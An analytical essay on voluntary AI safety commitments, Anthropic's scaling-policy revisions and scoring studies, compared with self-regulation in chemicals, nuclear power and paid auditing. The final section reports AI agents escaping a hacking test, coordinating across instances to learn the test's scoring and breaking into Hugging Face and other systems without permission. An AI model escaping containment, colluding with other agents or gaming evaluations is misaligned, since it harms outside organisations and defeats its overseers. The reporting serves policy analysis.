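In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-page document they signed. The companies said they would attack their own models to look for dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society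 and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released. Read literally, it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect, but nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

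At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would explain which levels of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels. This went further than the White House text because keeping the promise might mean giving up a product, although each company could choose its own definition of intolerable.

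Twelve companies have published frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Six others that promised one have not, including Mistral in France and Zhipu AI in China. Two prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the commitments. The six have faced embarrassment at most, because the commitments gave nobody the power to penalize them.

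The industry also has its own association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks, and members can use it to share information about risks. It can choose whom to admit and what to recommend, but it has no legal authority to inspect members, fine them or stop a release, and members who dislike its advice can leave. Some reformers would like to give it that legal authority.

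### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer promises to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developer tests whether a model has reached that threshold, and somebody at the company must decide whether the test results are convincing and the safeguards good enough.

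Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A year later, it added a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The worry is that such a system could improve its successors so quickly that the other dangers would arise before anyone was ready for them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways of reaching this threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and look likely to accelerate further.

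The doubling condition is demanding, since it requires two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years in one would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

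Anthropic's experts weigh the evidence rather than rely on a single test, and write a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a company employee, decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose.

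Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks for dangerous tendencies in Claude, and outside review of its Risk Reports. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter, and it does not promise to meet them unilaterally. Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe.

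As one of its safeguards, Anthropic planned to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's filters) that works at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. The result may well be right, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself.

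Anthropic has also changed the threshold, splitting the original version in two in March 2025 and revising the definition in April and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold has not been reached if AI speeds up research but something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays constant. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway progress. But an outsider trying to judge how close the company was to the threshold would have had to keep track of the changing definition.

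### What the compliance scores measure

Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept their White House promises by turning the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

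The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the other scores it reports.

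These scores reflect what companies disclosed better than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security could score zero for security if it published nothing about it. High scores can also mislead, since fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they make no models that produce them. The study also does not show that the promises changed anything, because some signatories would have tested and described their models anyway.

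The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with about 40% for the other companies. Membership may not explain the gap, because the same six had also signed in the first round and may simply have been the companies most interested in safety. One indicator also effectively rewarded membership by giving credit to companies that belonged to a body that shares information on risks. Inflection, the seventh company in the first round, scored 37%, so signing early did not guarantee a high score.

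The framework assessment, which first appeared in December 2025, used a tougher standard. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A company that said it "may consider" a step scored lower than one that said it would take that step.

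Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for the policy it had before the 2026 rewrite, and OpenAI got 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The scores look very low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a benchmark that a young industry would struggle to meet. A fairer comparison is with what competitors already do, and a company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

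The frameworks scored especially low on independent oversight. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any outside verification of their safeguards against misuse, and both left it to their own discretion. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, though it discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score.

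A framework can also look better than the company's behaviour. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August 2025, left them out. A score based only on the final text would miss this, and outsiders found out only because the draft was public. Checking whether a company keeps its less visible promises would require looking at its records and talking to its staff.

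### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the original version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A developer that pauses could lose its place in the market, a far greater sacrifice than publishing a report requires.

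The pledge seems to have affected what the company did. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025, and says it has taken such precautions even when unsure that a model had crossed a threshold. A safety framework is supposed to have these effects, but this is the company's own account, which also says the costs were reasonable. Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from many users bypassing the filters, not from a few employees stealing the weights.

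In February 2026 version 3.0 dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its own plans are public goals that it will report on, not firm commitments. A promise to delay survives for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold, but it depends on the competition:

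| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Delay until it matches them |
| At least one competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

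The last row is not in the policy but follows from the other two. Unfortunately, it is the situation a competitive industry seems most likely to produce. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, but the decision is still the company's.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Tests turned out to be less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that newer models are available by the time they finish. The federal government has also moved towards promoting growth and competitiveness. Some of the strongest safeguards may be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently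 not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose, and it deserves some credit for admitting the problem instead.

The policy's main argument for dropping the unilateral pledge is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a much better reason to carry on when the danger is misuse than when it is an accident with the company's own model, but the policy does not make this distinction.

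The change was also less of a reversal than it seems, because the old pledge already had an exception. Stelling and colleagues note that version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections. Version 3.4 overstates the old commitment by describing it as applying regardless of what other developers did. Under the new default, Anthropic can continue unless one of two exceptions applies, whereas it previously promised to stop unless it invoked an exception.

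thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers an exchange on the subject between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin listed the new policy, which he said abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop, among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei answered with a list of his own, including Anthropic's support for California's disclosure law, its aggressive filtering of biology requests, and its delay of a model called Mythos. thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive. But they do not really answer Calvin on this point, because a company can make many good decisions and still be free to make a bad one next time. Stelling and colleagues raise a further objection to measuring risk against competitors, which is that the whole industry's standards could fall together. Each company could truthfully say that its rivals were no better.

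One later revision strengthened the checks on management. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewer.

### When the threshold arrived

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, published two reports on Anthropic after gaining access to confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated-research threshold.

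The second report estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it said that capabilities were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. With a range that wide, the doubling condition might or might not hold. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

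Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, though he accepted that their absence made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is plausible, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to withhold the details. METR saw far more evidence than was available for the two scoring studies, but everyone else has to trust its reading of what the company withheld.

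On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment saying that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But the policy's promises to delay apply to models, so it is not obvious which of them take effect when the company has met the threshold and its newest released model has not. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy in such cases.

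On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no safety incident had prompted this, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

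Anthropic's decision shows that a developer can pause without having promised to, and it came less than two weeks after the company listed its shares. But in the same post, Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one his company adopted. The gap suggests he thinks developers should go further than Anthropic is yet willing to go alone.

### From voluntary promise to law

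Shared promises gave developers, researchers and lawmakers a common vocabulary. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Amodei says hiring is one way such practices spread. When recruits join because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise whatever policies they think Anthropic wants to hear about. A rival also has less reason to copy a practice if adopting it would hurt the company more than losing a few recruits.

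Publishing the frameworks was also useful. SaferAI could compare twelve companies only because they had put their policies in writing, and later negotiators could point to a clause that one developer had already accepted. GovAI says the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require developers to have them. Lawmakers would have found such requirements harder to write without them.

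Although the frameworks shared a format, they did not set a common standard, and the median framework was weaker than the best available provisions. Developers still chose their own thresholds, controlled most of the evidence and decided what to do when they fell short. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

Turning these documents into law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a regulator can then fine them for breaking their own frameworks. Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, partly so that its voluntary policy can concentrate on the worst risks. Calvin calls the legal document the weaker of the two and says it contains no binding commitments about how the company uses its models internally.

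## What self-regulation and paid auditors did in older industries

Like AI developers, companies in older industries have written their own safety rules and chosen the people who check them. American chemical makers adopted a shared code in 1989, but it did not noticeably improve its members' performance. The nuclear industry's self-regulation, which had a powerful regulator behind it, seems to have worked much better. A randomised trial in India and the collapse of Enron give some idea of what can happen when a company pays its own auditor.

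### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most people did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. A careful company could do little about this alone, since its rivals' accidents would still damage its reputation. Nash, who has studied self-regulatory codes, observes that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

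The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme's six codes covered more than 100 management practices, but they set procedures and let each company decide what results to aim for. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but could choose how much to cut and which kind. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have complied by using less office paper.

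Each member graded its own progress once a year on a form signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the grades. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it often limits how far rivals can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

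Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Optimists expected that regular meetings, shared know-how and embarrassment in front of other chief executives would get lagging companies to improve. Pessimists expected dirty companies to join for the reputation and do little. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified such problems in the programme.

King and Lenox tested the two views with government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample contained 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and those outside the programme served as the comparison group. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and its branch of the industry that year. They adjusted for size and branch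 because members tended to be large companies in dirty branches.

Even after the correction, dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. From 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but most of the acceleration was among non-members, whose annual improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 2 for members.

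The evidence that the programme made members worse is weak. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left, so this test could easily have missed an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, and the programme may have helped non-members, since its codes required members to audit their suppliers and customers. The much safer conclusion is that members did not improve faster than non-members, despite having promised to improve.

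The association later added some outside checking. Its representative responded to the study by citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says the study played a direct role in the programme's reform.

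The White House commitments and the safety frameworks share the main weaknesses of the original Responsible Care program. King and Lenox could at least use emissions data that federal law required every large facility to publish, but the studies that scored AI developers had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The containment held, but the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to nuclear power for lessons in 2011. Within a year of the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the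 United States has belonged to it since.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants with a mix of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. They judge a plant against "standards of excellence" that often go beyond federal rules, then give the utility a written report and an overall numerical score. In 2011 they were inspecting 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO describes the next steps in its part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. INPO checks whether the utility has fixed the problems. If the utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the utility's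 membership.

Suspension from INPO can affect a utility's insurance as well as its access to meetings. INPO's members have instructed it to pass its inspection reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they own collectively, and the results affect what each of them pays. The blogger Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC and not a neutral source, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance at all. He also argues that the Price-Anderson Act made the plants each other's insurers, because under it all reactor operators share the cost of a large accident at any one of them. The incentive he describes is real, since a utility that will have to help pay for its neighbour's accident has a good reason to want its neighbour inspected.

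INPO's power also comes from the NRC, which can shut a plant down and which the political scientist Joseph Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility to report it, and if the utility does not, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, write that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

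In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He may well be right, but this is harder to test than the effect of Responsible Care, because every operator joined INPO, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's recent figures are mostly good. The median plant now achieves more than 93% of its possible output, but emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows.

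INPO also does poorly on accountability to the public. The members' chief executives sit on its board and choose its head. An advisory council of outsiders can comment but has no vote. INPO keeps its reports confidential, arguing that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could misuse what they said. That argument is reasonable only if the inspector's findings can reach a regulator. Otherwise, the public would have to trust the industry's word that the inspections were working.

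In offshore oil drilling, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and served as the industry's chief lobbyist. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that the institute had technical expertise, but that its lobbying role compromised its work on safety. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The Interior Department had been adopting those standards as federal regulations, so the regulations had the same weakness. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both.

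INPO stays out of public campaigning for nuclear power to protect its credibility. The founders of SAFA, the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, could easily copy that rule.

### The Gujarat trial

Unlike INPO, which does not depend on any single plant for its income, auditors in many other industries depend on the companies they check. The best evidence on how this affects their reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water emissions. Each factory chose an auditor and paid it directly. On paper, the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

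Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly selected the other 233 for a reformed one, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
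2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the samples. Plants in the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

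Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at some plants in the usual system, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the trial | 240 | 233 |
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
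| Engineers' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the standard for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% broke it. The auditors apparently chose readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, which would pass without looking suspiciously good. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some auditors were clearly still skewing their results.

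Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a survey found emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the usual one. The drop was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual system account for part of the gap, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

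The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly those furthest above it. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest reporting changed behaviour, but apparently only where a serious penalty was likely.

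The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They caution that the results might fade over a longer period, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

### How client-paid auditors become lenient

A plant that can choose its auditor can look for one that will pass it. Auditors know they can gain clients by being known as lenient and lose them by being known as rigorous. A plant can even make payment depend on the auditor's findings.

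Price competition then makes the problem worse. If the auditor and the client both know the result in advance, taking samples is a waste of money, and an auditor who skips them can charge less. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. The usual fee was 24,000, so an auditor who did the job properly would have lost money on most clients.

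This explanation does not require auditors to be unusually dishonest. Some of the Gujarat firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported higher pollution when the plant was not choosing and paying them. This also counts against the argument by some psychologists that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, which would make reforming their pay rather pointless.

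The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings or take a bribe. If the plant still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable despite the checks.

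A client can also withhold access as well as money. An AI evaluator that charges a developer nothing still needs access to its models, and may worry that the developer won't invite it back.

### Enron and the audit of the auditors

Large American companies had the same arrangement with their accountants. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from its investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25m for auditing and $27m for consulting and other work, so a strict audit could have put both fees at risk. At the time, the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work under a system that the profession ran itself.

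Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ended that system for companies on the stock market and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board is a private non-profit with legal powers to decide who may audit public companies, inspect auditors' work, investigate them and fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and must approve its rules, and companies fund it through a compulsory fee. The Act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, which management had often done before.

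This includes a strong version of the back-checks from the Gujarat reforms, but little else from them. A company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The individual partner in charge must rotate, but the firm can stay for decades. Eleven years after the Act, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

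The compromise has some logic, because an accounting firm needs months to learn how a large company works, and a new firm every year would miss things an experienced one would catch. Duflo and colleagues accept this point and suggest that in such industries an outside authority could assign auditors for longer than a year.

### How much of this applies to AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, so each can see that its behaviour affects the reputation of all. Having so few companies is less helpful for auditing. A Gujarat auditor who upset one factory had hundreds of other possible clients, but an evaluator that falls out with one of five leading AI developers could lose a fifth of its market. There are also few evaluators with the necessary skills, which limits what random assignment could achieve.

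The industries differ much more in how hard their companies compete. Regulation sheltered American utilities from competition for much of INPO's history, so a utility lost little by letting a neighbour's engineers see how it ran a reactor. AI developers could lose a lot by doing the same. Anthropic, which redacted METR's reports partly to keep details from rivals, would be very unlikely to let OpenAI's staff inspect the same material. An AI version of INPO would therefore need inspectors who do not work for competitors.

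It would also need to work faster. A reactor changes little in the 24 months between visits, but METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared in November, when the company already had newer ones.

AI developers have not yet had an accident like Three Mile Island. That accident caused no immediate deaths, so it may not take a disaster on the scale of Bhopal to frighten an industry into cooperating. The break-in at Hugging Face could have a similar effect if the public blames AI developers in general and not just OpenAI. But fear for a shared reputation was not enough to make Responsible Care effective. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that the Deepwater Horizon commission saw another condition in both nuclear power and oil, where companies cannot operate without the government's permission. American AI developers do not need an operating licence, and no law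 makes them pay for one another's accidents. Congress could change either of these before a disaster happens.

Measurement is the most serious difficulty. The limit for airborne particles in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an engineer with the same equipment could repeat an auditor's reading a few days later. Catastrophic risk from AI has no such unit, the harm has mostly not happened yet, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about the same model. On this view, it makes little sense to borrow auditing rules from an industry where auditors knew exactly what to measure.

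However, the auditors in Gujarat had reliable instruments and clear limits, and they still reported false numbers because their clients wanted them. Enron's auditors also had decades of accounting standards to follow. When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a motive to be lenient, whether it is measuring smoke or judging an AI model. If anything, vague standards make this motive more dangerous, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false reading.

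Some of the Gujarat reforms would therefore work much the same way for AI. A central fund can pay evaluators, and someone other than the developer can choose them, even if nobody agrees on how to measure the risk. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be a mistake for now, because there is no true measurement of risk to compare their findings with, and it might just reward agreement with the majority. A second team could still check whether the first ran the tests it described, saw the records it cited and reported results the developer disliked. The trial cannot show that this partial version would be enough, since it tested only the full package. The reforms' effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity.

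## After the Hugging Face breach: embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Frontier AI developers let outsiders test their models long before 2026, but on terms the developers set. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions before release since GPT-4. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) still let developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. It listed confirming the developer's own conclusions as one of the assessors' main functions. A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its own staff. So far Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise.

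### The breach

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The break-in hurt nobody and did little financial damage, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*.

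OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which the test should have isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The investigators had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three of them had far more material than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. AI agents are probably better at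 counting messages than at explaining motives, so the scale of the collaboration is better established than the reason for it.

Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own, and by September it was hard to blame one company's carelessness. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has reported a testing incident. OpenAI reviewed its records and found an earlier case, from June, in which a model took internal files and credentials from an Australian government agency.

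Outside testers were involved in some of these failures. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which models exceeded a test's intended limits. All four of Anthropic's cases happened during evaluations run by an outside partner, and Zhang, in The Korea Times, attributes them to miscommunication between the two companies and badly secured tests. Using an outside evaluator can therefore add a risk as well as a check, especially when the test involves having a model attack something.

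### Amodei's plan and Altman's pledge

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on developers to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the breach had shown what a badly behaved group of agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast is speculative and comes from the head of a rival company, though Amodei added that every developer should act as if the breach had happened to it.

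He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to misbehave in ways worth studying. Today's models, in his view, could teach researchers a great deal if they had an extra year or two. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier AI developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
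2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. The second step needs government support, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

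Embedded evaluators would also make the second step more practical, because they could tell each company whether its rivals were complying without revealing trade secrets. This works only if every developer gives them similar access, so Anthropic and OpenAI each have a direct interest in the terms the other offers evaluators.

Altman responded that employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expected companies to hold back new capabilities from the public but doubted that research itself would slow. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought a company unsure of a product's safety should not release it. That rule leaves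 the company to judge safety and does not address accidents during testing, such as the one in July.

Karpf wants regulation to change the incentives behind the race. Amodei also wants laws, but thinks companies should start setting standards together before any are passed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### What six companies signed

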